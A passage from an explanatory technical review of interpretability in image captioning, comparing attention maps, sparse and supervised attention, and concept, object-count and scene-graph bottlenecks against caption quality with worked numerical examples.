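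The edit was also milder than it sounds. The researchers gave patches inside the box a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, and then applied a softmax, so a patch inside the box had only e, or 2.7, times the weight of one outside. If the box covers 39 of the 196 patches, these get

39 × 2.72 / (39 × 2.72 + 157) = 0.40

of the weight, and 60% remains outside the box. Larger contrasts made the captions worse, with one calling a dog a polar bear, probably because the model had never seen such concentrated maps in training. The supervised TAB learned from maps with a single bright patch, which may be one reason why it copes with such an edit. The results for the older captioner therefore show weak control under a weak edit, and its maps might have more influence than 9% suggests.

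Pandey and colleagues tested whether the attention maps of a captioner of the same type locate the objects it names. Whenever the captioner named an annotated object, they compared its map with the object's bounding box. The average cosine similarity was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for maps with 20 randomly chosen patches, even though the model was trained without bounding boxes.

This comparison overstates the result, because a map spread evenly over the image also scores well on cosine similarity. If a box covers a quarter of the image, the even map's similarity to it is √0.25, or 0.50. A fairer comparison uses only the 20 patches with the highest attention weights, so that both maps have the same number of patches. Their similarity was 0.43, still clearly above 0.24. This kind of captioner's maps tend to point towards the named object, although moving them has a limited effect.

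Caption quality can improve while localization gets worse. *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* checked whether each noun in a caption matched the image region with the highest score in a post-hoc explanation. When a plain transformer captioner received patches instead of regions from an object detector, its CIDEr score rose by 5 to 6 points, but the share of matching nouns fell from about 79% to 69% on the strictest version of the test.

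### The debate over attention as explanation

Sadler and colleagues ran their experiment during a dispute about whether attention weights explain the predictions of text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often find a very different attention map for the same input that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two maps that highlight different words lead to the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

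Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set attention weights to zero and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest weights had more effect than removing random ones, but often a large share of the weights had to be removed before the decision changed. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to an input's importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that a trained model could have produced those weights. They instead trained complete models to give similar predictions with different maps, with success that varied by dataset. On some datasets, a model with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with learned weights, so these datasets couldn't be used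 to test whether the weights mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred fixed weights to a simpler model that treated each word separately. The normally trained weights helped this model more than the alternatives did, so they contained information about which words mattered.

They also pointed out that people expect different things from an explanation. An alternative map is a problem for someone who wants the only possible account of a prediction, but less so for someone who wants one plausible account.

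Part of the criticism doesn't apply to TAB. In the older text models, each word's vector already contained information about its neighbours, so moving attention weight from one word to another could have little effect. In TAB, image information can't bypass the attention map, as the zeroing experiment confirms. But TAB's patch vectors, like the word vectors in those models, already contain information from their surroundings, so a bright patch on the map doesn't show exactly where the information came from.

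### Attention in large vision-language models

Studies of larger models mostly use short answers rather than captions, but they show that both tests become much harder when a model has hundreds of heads. Attention weights over patches contain useful information. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) stopped the text from attending to selected patches. Blocking the 10% of patches with the highest attention lowered performance on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, by more than half. Performance remained stable when the 90% with the lowest attention were blocked.

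But some bright patches are irrelevant. *See What You Are Told* (2025) traces many of them to attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention because a few numbers in their vectors are extremely large. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) studied models that process video and sound. Sinks dominated the attention to video in the later layers, but no information about the video or sound reached the answer through those layers. A heat map from such a layer would show bright regions that contributed nothing to the answer.

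Parallel heads can also cause false negatives in the control test. Kim and colleagues found that a fairly small group of heads was enough to recover 80% of the answer's score, but they had to block far more heads to bring the score below 20%. The difference grew with model size. Large models apparently have many spare heads, so an edit can fail even if it targets heads that the model normally uses.

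Whole routes can also replace each other. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question, then copied the internal vectors of the question's words from one run into the other. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, 96.7% of its answers still matched the image whose patch vectors had been left in place, so the last position had evidently got the object's identity directly from the patches. For spatial relations such as left and right, 91.4% of the answers instead matched the image that the copied word vectors came from, so the information had first moved from the patches to the question's words.

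When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model switched to the route through the question and kept its accuracy. They conclude that blocking attention can show what a model can do rather than what it normally does. If a caption doesn't change when an attention map is edited, the map may have been irrelevant, or the model may have received the same information by another route. A complete bottleneck removes this ambiguity because it leaves no other route.

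Even a successful edit can be misleading. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used 12 methods to select 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B that attend strongly to the image region mentioned in a question. They compared each selection with random heads from the same layers. As the model answered multiple-choice questions about four photographs in a grid, they forced the heads to attend to either the photograph with the right answer or one with a wrong answer.

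For one selection, the probability of the right answer was 0.148 higher when the heads attended to the right photograph, but the average increase for the random sets was 0.147, so this result is not evidence that the selected heads in particular control the answer. None of the 12 selections was significantly better than its random sets. Results for the random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a selection with a single random set, as some earlier studies had done, could make it look either excellent or useless.

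The same heads did differ from random sets in another test. Kadir and Sonntag blocked all attention from these heads to the image while the model identified an object. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.126 more when the image showed the object than when it showed something unrelated. For random sets, the difference was about zero. The model needed these particular heads to recognise the object, but they steered its answer no better than random sets from the same layers did on average.

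## Selecting fewer regions and supervising where the model looks

Before TAB, researchers had tried milder ways to make attention easier to read. Some captioners pick a single region for each word, some set many weights to exactly zero, and some learn their attention maps from regions annotators marked. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2021 and uses small recurrent captioners, which carry a state vector from each word to the next. That vector can hold information from regions the model attended to earlier, so none of these designs is a complete bottleneck.

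### Hard attention

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu et al., 2015) compared two kinds of attention. Soft attention passes on the usual weighted average of the region vectors. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, draws one region at random for each word, and passes on only that region's vector.

In the earlier example with weights of 0.67 for a dog, 0.24 for grass and 0.09 for sky, soft attention always returns (0.76, 0.33). Hard attention returns the dog's value vector, (1, 0), in 67% of draws, the grass's in 24% and the sky's in 9%. The average over many draws approaches the soft result, but each word uses only one region, so a display can mark it with a single square.

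Random draws make training harder. Ordinary training asks how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, but a tiny change in the dog's weight almost never changes which region the model draws. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient with a method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The model draws one region per word, and the main part of the estimate is

∂log p(y | s)/∂W + λ (log p(y | s) − b) ∂log p(s)/∂W,

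averaged over the draws. Here y is the reference caption, s is the series of drawn regions, W stands for the model's parameters, and λ is a constant. The number b is a running average of log p(y | s) from earlier training steps. The first term trains the model to write the caption from the regions it drew. The second makes those regions more likely if they led to a better result than usual and less likely if they led to a worse one.

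Suppose b is −1.5 for a one-word caption. The model draws the dog region, and the right word gets a log probability of −0.5, which is 1 higher than usual. The second term then changes the three attention scores by (0.33, −0.24, −0.09), raising the dog's and lowering the others. If the model instead draws the sky and the log probability is −3.5, the changes are (1.34, 0.48, −1.82). Without b, even the successful draw would lower the dog's score, because log probabilities are never positive. The estimate is still noisy because it depends on which regions the model draws. To reduce the noise, the researchers also rewarded less concentrated probabilities and used the soft average instead of a drawn region about half the time.

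| Dataset | Soft BLEU-4 | Hard BLEU-4 | Soft METEOR | Hard METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| MS COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Hard attention has a higher BLEU-4 score than soft attention on all three datasets, but its METEOR score is almost equal to soft attention's on Flickr30k and lower on MS COCO. The models also differ in more than the random draw. The soft model has a gate that scales the image vector at each word and an extra loss that encourages it to cover every region over the course of the caption, and the hard model has neither.

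A later replication makes hard attention's BLEU-4 advantage look even smaller. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) retrained the soft model and got a BLEU-4 of 20.1 on Flickr30k and 26.9 on MS COCO, both above the original hard model's scores. Retraining the same design therefore changed the score more than switching from soft to hard attention had. These results don't suggest that picking one region per word lowers caption quality much, but they don't establish that it improves quality either.

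The single square also does not show every region that can influence the caption. The recurrent network's starting state comes from the average of all region vectors, so every region can have an effect before the first draw.

### Setting weights to zero with sparsemax

Softmax gives every region some weight, however small. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, can give a region exactly zero. It finds the set of weights p closest to the scores z,

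sparsemax(z) = argmin ½‖p − z‖²,

where the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is whatever number makes the remaining weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, it is 0.25:

| Region | Score | Softmax | Score − τ | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.506 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
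| Grass | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.186 | −0.25 | 0 |

The sky now contributes nothing to the output, whatever its value vector contains. If the scores were twice as large, τ would be 1 and the dog would get all the weight, as in hard attention. Softmax on those doubled scores would still leave a third of the weight on grass and sky combined. Sparsemax involves no random draw, unlike hard attention, so it can be trained in the ordinary way.

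Sparsemax ignores where the regions are, so its map may consist of scattered squares. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (Niculae and Blondel, 2017) had dealt with a similar problem in text by encouraging neighbouring words to share the same weight. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (Martins, Niculae and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to images with TVMAX, which adds a penalty to the sparsemax formula for every difference in weight between adjacent squares. In a row of three squares, the differences add up to 1 for weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, but only to 0.5 for weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. TVMAX therefore favours the second map, which marks one connected area.

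The 2020 version of the study tests both captioning and question answering. The captioner divides the image into 8 × 8 squares. These are its results on MS COCO, with CIDEr multiplied by 100 and human ratings from 1 to 5:

| Attention | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE | Rating of caption | Rating of attended area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.7 | 29.9 | 18.4 | 3.50 | 3.38 |
| Sparsemax | 99.0 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 3.71 | 3.89 |
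| TVMAX | 97.4 | 29.9 | 18.5 | 3.87 | 4.10 |

Both sparse methods matched or beat softmax on every measure. Sparsemax did better on the automatic scores, but people preferred the captions from TVMAX. Differences of one or two points on an automatic score could easily come from chance variation between training runs. On Flickr30k the three methods were closer, with SPICE scores of 13.5, 13.7 and 13.3. In question answering, the best sparse model that used the same kind of image features had an accuracy of 66.17%, compared with 65.97% for softmax.

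Less repetition may explain why people preferred the TVMAX captions. In one example, the softmax model attended to the whole image at every step and wrote "bowl of fruit" more than once. Martins and colleagues measured how much the attention map changed from word to word, using a distance that is 0 for identical maps. The distance averaged 0.12 for softmax, 0.29 for sparsemax and 0.34 for TVMAX. The score for repeated phrases fell from 3.76 with softmax to 3.17 with TVMAX, even though the TVMAX captions were slightly longer. The TVMAX captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects in the image (28.2% against 27.4%).

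The maps are less selective than the word "sparse" suggests. On average, sparsemax gave zero weight to 34% of the image and TVMAX to 25%, leaving some weight on about 42 and 48 of the 64 squares, respectively. Human raters judged the areas attended to in the sparse maps more relevant, but their ratings don't show whether a map controls the caption.

In this captioner, a region with zero weight can still influence the word choice. The model attends to the image twice for each word, once before it updates its state vector and once after. Martins and colleagues made only the second step sparse. The first still uses softmax, which gives every region some weight, so every region contributes to the state vector that helps choose the word. Making both steps sparse would reduce this hidden influence, but the state vector would still carry over information from earlier words.

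### Training the map on marked regions

Neither sparsemax nor hard attention tells the model which region is the right one. Liu and colleagues added that information to the soft captioner of Xu and colleagues. Flickr30k has an extended version, Flickr30k Entities, in which annotators drew a box around the object that each noun phrase describes. For a word with a box, the extra loss is

−Σᵢ βᵢ log αᵢ,

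where αᵢ is the model's weight on square i. The target βᵢ spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the squares inside the box, whereas TAB's attention loss aims at a single patch. Words such as "a" and "is" add nothing to the loss.

MS COCO outlines objects from 80 classes but doesn't link its captions to regions, so the researchers matched each noun to the classes with similar meanings. For example, they matched "boy" to the regions labelled "person". This weaker supervision was sometimes wrong, such as when "girl" and "woman" in the same caption were both matched to every person in the picture.

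The researchers then measured attention correctness, the share of a word's attention weight that falls inside the right box. For noun phrases in the model's own captions, supervision raised the average on Flickr30k from 0.52 to 0.58. Evenly spread attention would score 0.40. Scores rose most for small objects, from 0.25 to 0.37, and hardly changed for large ones.

Caption scores also rose. BLEU-4 went from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on MS COCO, and METEOR rose by 0.11 and 0.32. Liu and colleagues call the BLEU-4 gains significant, but they give no error bars, and the BLEU-4 scores of their replication of the soft model differed from the original's by 1.0 and 2.6 points.

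They also found that captions were better when attention was more accurate. They split the test images into three groups by the unsupervised model's attention correctness, and BLEU-4 was 28.1 in the most accurate group and 25.4 in the least accurate. This is weak evidence that accurate attention causes good captions, because a photograph with one large object is easy both to describe and to attend to correctly. Even a uniform map puts 74% of its weight inside a large box.

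Supervision of this kind closes no route from image to caption, so a higher score says nothing about what a bottleneck would cost.

### The same boxes, with and without better captions

Later work measured captions together with grounding, which means linking a word in the caption to the region it describes. *Grounded Video Description* (Zhou, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2018) introduced ActivityNet-Entities, a dataset with 158,000 bounding boxes for about 52,000 video segments. The paper's captioner receives candidate regions from an object detector and computes an attention map over them for each word. It can learn from the boxes through three losses, one for attention, one for classifying regions and one for finding a named object.

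Two scores, F1-all and F1-loc, measure grounding in generated captions. Suppose a caption names four objects, the reference names five, and three appear in both. For one of those three, the region with the most attention overlaps sufficiently with the annotators' box. F1-all counts errors in naming as well as location, so it equals 2 × 1/(4 + 5), or 0.22. F1-loc considers only the correctly named objects, so it equals 2 × 1/(3 + 3), or 0.33. The published figures look very low because they are averages over hundreds of object classes, with zero for any class the model never names.

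On the validation videos, the best model trained without boxes had a CIDEr of 45.6 and an F1-loc of 12.7%. The model trained with the attention and classification losses scored 47.5 and 24.1%. On Flickr30k Entities, CIDEr rose from 60.1 to 62.3 and F1-loc from 11.7% to 22.2%. In both cases the supervised model also had an extra layer that lets regions exchange information, so the boxes may not account for all of the improvement.

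Human judges compared the supervised and unsupervised models' captions for 329 test videos. They preferred the supervised model's caption about 6 percentage points more often, and rated more than a third of the pairs equal. If each video received only one vote, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +15 points, but several votes per video would narrow it.

Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision*, rebuilt the captioner without the additional layer and trained each version five times. They also simulated a perfect object detector by replacing the detected regions with the annotators' boxes and the true object names. The table gives average scores. Cyclical training, their own method, trains the attention without boxes.

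| Training | Flickr30k CIDEr | Flickr30k F1-loc | Video CIDEr | Video F1-loc | Perfect detector CIDEr | Perfect detector F1-loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 59.6 | 11.8% | 45.9 | 12.0% | 76.3 | 48.7% |
| With boxes | 61.1 | 22.8% | 45.0 | 25.0% | 76.5 | 52.8% |
| Cyclical | 61.4 | 13.5% | 46.4 | 15.8% | 80.2 | 54.5% |

On photographs, supervision with boxes nearly doubled F1-loc, and CIDEr rose by 1.5 points. On videos, it more than doubled F1-loc, but CIDEr fell by 0.9, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues had found. The missing layer may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues had added it to supply context from other regions, after noticing in preliminary experiments that supervising region attention didn't necessarily improve the captions. The difference may also be due to chance, because both changes are small and ActivityNet-Entities has only one reference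 caption per segment.

### Better grounding without boxes

Cyclical training rests on the idea that someone who has named an object correctly should be able to point to it. The captioner first writes a caption. A small extra layer, the localizer, then receives one generated word at a time, such as "dog", and computes a weight for every region from that word alone. The same captioner then has to produce the reference caption using the localizer's region weights instead of its own attention weights.

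If the localizer picks the grass for "dog", the captioner is less likely to generate "dog" in the last step, so training pushes the localizer towards the animal. Because the first and last steps share their parameters, the captioner's attention also improves. The localizer isn't needed after training, so the finished model is no slower than the original.

The improvement in grounding is modest. Ten people compared the regions that the two models attended to for each noun and verb. They preferred the cyclical model's region for 28.1% of words and the ordinary model's for 24.8%, and saw no clear difference for the rest.

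*Distributed Attention for Grounded Image Captioning* (2021) describes a method whose results come closer to those of supervised training. Without box supervision, it raised F1-loc on the validation videos from 12.7% to 21.1%, and caption quality stayed about the same. It was weaker on F1-all, reaching only 5.3% compared with 7.1% for Zhou and colleagues' supervised model.

### Why the two kinds of score can come apart

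The captioners in these studies can name an object without attending to it. In the video model, the decoder also receives a summary of the whole clip and a separate attention map over entire frames. The recurrent state can supply a word from memory, and the words already written often make the next one easy to predict.

A comparison by Zhou and colleagues shows that captions can depend very little on the map. When they added the layer that lets regions exchange information but trained without boxes, the region with the highest weight was correct for 2.4% of object words in the reference captions, down from 14.9%, yet CIDEr fell only from 45.6 to 44.6. They suspect that the exchange confuses the attention step. The map may also matter less once each region's vector contains information about the others.

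Ma and colleagues tried adding a loss that forced the captioner's attention to match the localizer's, which is often wrong early in training. Grounding didn't improve. Giving this loss more weight lowered the grounding score, F1-all, to 3.2%, below the ordinary model's 4.2%, yet the captions eventually became just as good after training for 1.5 times as long. The researchers think the part of the captioner that generates words had stopped relying on the attended regions.

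Even a captioner that does use its map may gain little from attending to the right place, because it still has to recognise what is there. The perfect detector, which solves the recognition problem, raised CIDEr on Flickr30k from 59.6 to 76.3 without any attention supervision. Adding boxes brought only another 0.2 points. The first gain was so large partly because the model received the true object names, which are the words that CIDEr rewards. Similarly, moving TAB's attention to the right patch corrected only about a quarter of the wrong names.

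Where captions did improve, better attention may not be the cause. Zhou and colleagues used boxes labelled with object names, and their classification loss teaches the model to recognise those objects. Cyclical training makes the captioner write every reference caption a second time from different inputs, which may keep it from memorising the training set, whether or not anyone looks at the attention map. With the perfect detector, cyclical training raised CIDEr by 3.9 points, while Ma and colleagues report that the supervised model overfitted.

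Supervision also helps most where annotations are plentiful. On Flickr30k Entities, its grounding advantage over cyclical training was largest for the 50 most common object classes and shrank for rarer ones, so a user who checks the map for an unusual object would benefit least.

### Redirecting attention in large models

Experiments that compare large vision-language models with and without grounding, and report both grounding and caption quality, seem to be rare. More recent work often changes attention in a model that is already trained. Zhao and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-7B attends to important objects only briefly. When asked whether a woman was wearing a black shirt, it attended to the woman and the shirt in layer 14 and then mostly stopped.

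The method keeps a running record of which patches have received attention. From the second layer on, each layer's attention map is 80% its own attention and 20% this record, rescaled afterwards. The mixing stops once the model's confidence in its next word is fairly high. On the AMBER benchmark, accuracy on questions about objects, their attributes and their relations rose from 72.1% to 76.2%. In captions, the method reduced the share of absent objects but also lowered coverage. Attention remains spread over many heads and layers, so readers don't get a simple map of it, and AMBER doesn't test whether the model attended to the objects it named.

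Training some heads of a large model on boxes would be the closest equivalent to the older experiments. Those heads would probably produce convincing maps, but editing the maps might not change the captions, as with TAB's 12-head baseline.

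## Concept lists, object lists and scene graphs as the only input to the caption

Some researchers give the language model only named things from the image, such as "dog", "three people" or "man riding horse", instead of constraining attention. The form of these entries affects how much the caption can get right.

### Two steps from image to answer

Most work on this design concerns classification. A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept and then works out its answer from those scores alone. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, give the usual training loss, averaged over the training images, as

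L(h(g(x)), y) + α Σₖ L(g(x)ₖ, cₖ).

The function g turns the image x into concept scores, h turns the scores into an answer, and y is the correct answer. The label cₖ is 1 if concept k is present and 0 if it isn't, and L is a standard loss such as cross-entropy. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second trains each score to match its concept's label. α sets the balance between them, and if it were 0, the scores would not be trained to match the concepts they are named after.

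Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a game of fetch or a walk. It gives "dog" a score of 0.9 and "frisbee" a score of 0.2, although both are present. With invented weights, the second step computes

fetch = 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.7

walk = 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8.

A softmax then gives the right answer, "fetch", a probability of only 0.475. The loss for the answer is −ln 0.475, or 0.74, and the loss for the concepts is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.2, or 1.71. With α = 0.5, the total loss is 1.60. A user who reads the concept scores can see that the model missed the frisbee. Raising the frisbee score to 1 by hand increases the total for "fetch" to 4.9 and its probability to 0.96.

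A model can score concepts correctly and still give an answer that doesn't make sense. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, point out that a classifier may learn to recognise a tiger by the jungle around it. They prevent this by letting each class use only the concepts that describe it. A captioner that had learned the same association could mention a tiger when captioning a picture of an empty jungle, even though its concept list contained no tiger.

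### What a sentence needs that a label doesn't

In captioning, the output is a series of words, which the language model predicts one at a time as usual, but with the concept scores g(x) in place of the image vectors. The model has to determine which concepts to mention and in what order, how many of each thing there are, where they are, and who is doing what to whom, but a list of concept scores doesn't directly contain any of this.

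Consider a photograph in which a brown dog chases a white dog across a lawn while a woman to their right holds a frisbee. Three readable layers could represent it as follows:

- **Concept list:** dog, woman, lawn, frisbee, brown, white, chase, hold.
- **Counted objects:** 2 dogs, 1 person, 1 frisbee.
- **Scene graph:** brown dog – chasing – white dog; woman – holding – frisbee; both dogs – on – lawn.

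A layer fully supports a caption only if the caption is true of every image that would produce the same entries. The table applies this test to five true captions.

| True caption | Concept list | Counted objects | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, a woman and a frisbee | yes | no | yes |
| Two dogs and one person | no | yes | yes |
| A brown dog chases a white dog | no | no | yes |
| The dogs are to the left of the woman | no | no | only with object positions |
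| The white dog looks back as it runs | no | no | no |

If the white dog were chasing the brown one, the concept list would be the same. A model that always chooses the most probable word would then write the same caption for both photographs, and if that caption said which dog was chasing the other, it would be wrong for one of them.

The language model can often infer how the listed concepts are related. If the list contains "man", "horse" and "ride", the man is almost certainly riding the horse. Most photographs in a captioning benchmark are similarly ordinary, so a concept list that omits all information about relations may lower the average caption score very little.

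### Word scores that improved captions

*What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language Problems?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2015) tested a concept list after most captioners had switched to passing image features straight to the language model. Its attributes were the 256 most common words in the MS COCO training captions, including verbs and adjectives. A network scored each attribute for the whole image and for 50 regions, and kept each attribute's highest score. A small recurrent language model received these 256 scores once, before the first word, as its only visual information.

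The table shows CIDEr on MS COCO, multiplied by 100. VGG is a standard image network of the time.

| Image input to the language model | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| VGG features | 56 |
| VGG features after training on the attributes | 73 |
| Attribute scores from a linear classifier on those trained features | 82 |
| Attribute scores from the region-based network | 94 |
| True attributes | 107 |

The features trained on the attributes are the best baseline because they were trained with the same labels as the bottleneck. The linear classifier computes its scores from these features, so the scores can't contain any information about a test image that the baseline lacks. Captions generated from the scores still had a CIDEr 9 points higher than captions generated from the features. The region-based network added another 12 points, but it also processed parts of the image separately, which the baseline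 didn't do.

Wu and colleagues found a similar improvement in question answering and suggest that the attribute layer discards irrelevant details, which the language model might otherwise learn to associate with particular words. Consistent with this explanation, BLEU-1 (the score for single words) fell from 74 to 71 when they gave the language model the image features as well as the attributes. The language model could in principle ignore the extra input, so the lower score must come from how it learned with limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues described this kind of gain from restriction for classifiers.

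The study doesn't show that concept lists improve captions in general. Its baseline was weak even compared with models from the next few years, and the paper gives no error bars. CIDEr may also favour this design, because a model that builds sentences from the most common caption words is likely to write typical captions. On the official MS COCO test, Wu and colleagues' model had a CIDEr of 92, compared with 85 for human-written captions. The score of 107 for true attributes is inflated too, because those attributes are words from each photograph's own reference captions.

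### Eighty object counts

Wang, Madhyastha and Specia (2018), in *Object Counts! Bringing Explicit Detections Back into Image Captioning*, reduced the input much further. Their recurrent captioner received only 80 numbers, which gave the number of people, dogs, chairs and so on in the photograph. It received no image features. The researchers compared several versions, using either an object detector or the MS COCO annotators' own labels:

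| Image input | CIDEr with detector | CIDEr with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Each object present or absent | 70.3 | 75.1 |
| Object counts | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Counts and size of the largest instance | 76.9 | 83.6 |
| Counts, size and distance from the centre | 74.3 | 84.9 |

The same captioner scored 74.9 with features from a standard image network, so the 80 counts did as well as the features. Including how many objects there were, rather than only which ones, raised the score by about 5 points. Adding both size and distance raised the score when the objects were correct but lowered it when they came from the detector, perhaps because the detector's errors affected the counts, sizes and distances alike.

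This comparison is less favourable to the counts than it appears. The detector had learned the 80 categories from annotated objects, and no baseline used those annotations without the bottleneck. The captioner also scored far below the best models. *Are scene graphs good enough to improve Image Captioning?* (Milewski, Moens and Calixto, 2020) lists a score of 113.5 for a captioner, also from 2018, that attends to features of detected regions. A tie at 75 doesn't show that object counts could replace region features in a model like that.

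Wang and colleagues suggest that the counts work because the dataset is repetitive. Of the 5,000 test photographs, 2,301 had the same counts as at least five training photographs. The captioner must give all photographs with the same counts the same caption, which is often good enough to match the references.

When the input omits the number of objects, the language model can get that number wrong in the caption. In one experiment, the input gave only the position of one person in a kitchen. When the person was nearest the centre, the caption was "a man in a kitchen preparing food in a kitchen". When the person was farthest from the centre, it was "a group of people standing around a kitchen counter". The model had apparently learned that photographs with a person near the edge often show several people.

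When the input gave the true width and height of up to ten instances of each object, the model reached a CIDEr score of 87.0. Adjusting its training settings for this input raised the score to 92.0. The same adjustment raised the score for plain counts only from 80.7 to 83.4, so the apparent benefit of the extra detail depended partly on the settings.

### Scene graphs without image features

Scene graphs can preserve the relations between objects that lists lose. *In Defense of Scene Graphs for Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Tripathi and colleagues, 2021) introduces SG2Caps, a captioner that receives only the labels in a graph and the boxes around its objects. One network detects objects from 150 classes and predicts their attributes and relations. The researchers discard objects with a confidence below 0.25, relations below 0.30, and attributes at or below 0.90. A second graph adds people's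 actions, such as throwing a ball, and objects from the MS COCO categories.

SG2Caps computes a vector for each entry from its labels and its neighbours in the graph. The vector for a relation depends on the subject, the relation and the object in that order, so "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog" give different vectors. As it writes each word, the language model attends to the entries and also receives the average of them all, so a high attention weight on one entry doesn't mean that the word came from that entry alone.

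| Image input | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Labels from the first graph | 92.6 |
| Labels and boxes | 97.4 |
| Labels, boxes and the second graph | 104.4 |
| All of these and a vector for the whole image | 106.6 |

Leaving out the whole-image vector lowered the score by only 2.2 points. This is the closest comparison of the captioner with and without its bottleneck, but the vector summarizes the image in just 256 numbers. SGAE, a captioner that uses graphs together with detailed features of each region, scored 116.7, which is 12.3 points higher than SG2Caps. That gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the bottleneck lowers caption quality either, because SGAE also has a memory trained on graphs from text, while SG2Caps learns from additional annotations of people's actions. Nguyen and colleagues raised SG2Caps's score to 112.3 by rewarding high CIDEr directly during training, but SGAE's 116.7 comes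 from ordinary training, so comparing those two figures would understate the gap.

The researchers attribute the gain from the second graph to people's actions, but it may be partly due to the detected MS COCO objects that the graph adds. Actions appear in the graph for only 1,912 of the 5,000 test images, while the graph adds objects for the others as well. A version with the objects but not the actions would show how much the actions contribute.

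Choosing what to mention turned out to be as important as recognising it. The researchers trained a captioner on graphs that a program had extracted from human captions. It had a CIDEr score of 158.6 when given graphs from the reference captions and 31.5 when given graphs from the images. The first score is inflated because the input came from the references, but the size of the drop shows how much the two kinds of graph differ. For a photograph of a man on a motorcycle, the graph from the caption contains the man, the motorcycle and a flag, while the graph from the image also lists a wheel, a tyre, a window and a pole.

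Training directly on graphs from images avoids much of this mismatch, as the scores for SG2Caps show, but it doesn't solve the problem of selecting what to describe. Where one reference caption describes "a woman on a paddle board with people in the background", SG2Caps produced "a group of people standing in the water with a surfboard". Its graph can list several people near a board without showing which person is the main subject.

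### Concepts alongside image features

Many models that include readable concepts also let image features reach the language model. Milewski and colleagues added scene graphs to a captioner that already used features of detected objects. The best versions with graphs scored 109.9 on CIDEr, compared with 109.2 without them, and the researchers found no significant difference overall. High-quality graphs brought gains of up to 3.3 points, but the predicted graphs were usually poor. The design doesn't force the caption to agree with the graph, so a correct graph beside a caption is not evidence that the caption came from it.

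Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, took a different approach to captioning videos. A statistical method extracted 100 topics from the human descriptions, each a group of related words such as "road, street, drive". The training loss was

−log p(y | x) + λ ‖f(v̄) − s‖².

The first term is the usual captioning loss for video x and description y. In the second, v̄ is the average of the video's features, f is a small network that predicts the topics from them, and s contains a 1 for each topic in the descriptions and a 0 for every other topic. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

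The loss encourages the features to contain the topics, but the language model still attends to the full features of all 28 sampled frames, so the topics are not a bottleneck. The researchers avoided making the features an exact copy of the topics because they expected this to harm the captions. Their design resembles the control in which Koh and colleagues gave a classifier concept labels without restricting it.

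Dong and colleagues named features by setting each one to zero in turn and finding which caused the largest drop in the prediction for a topic. A feature can respond to several topics, but they display only one name for it, "for simplicity". They also describe how users can correct wrong captions using these names. Such a correction may work well without revealing everything the feature contributes.

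Concepts are especially attractive in medicine, where a doctor could check each finding before accepting a report. In *Automatic Radiology Report Generation based on Multi-view Image Fusion*, Yuan, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder to recognise 14 common findings in chest X-rays and fed medical concepts into each step of the report generator. The generator also uses image features, so its scores don't show how good reports written from concepts alone would be.

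More recent medical work uses concepts as a stricter bottleneck, but for diagnosis rather than captioning. In *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model*, Lin, Zhang and Lu (2025) describe a disease classifier whose visual input is a vector of concept scores. A language model extracts candidate concepts from medical reports, and the researchers keep those whose similarity to disease names varies most across diseases. If accompanying text clearly states that a concept is present, they set its score to 1.

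This way of choosing concepts suits diagnosis better than report writing. A pacemaker, for instance, may be little help in identifying a patient's lung disease, but a report should still mention it. High diagnostic accuracy would therefore not show that the same concepts are enough for a complete report. To test that, researchers would have to compare concept-only reports with those of an unconstrained model trained on the same findings, and check for omissions as well as errors.

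### Leakage through soft scores

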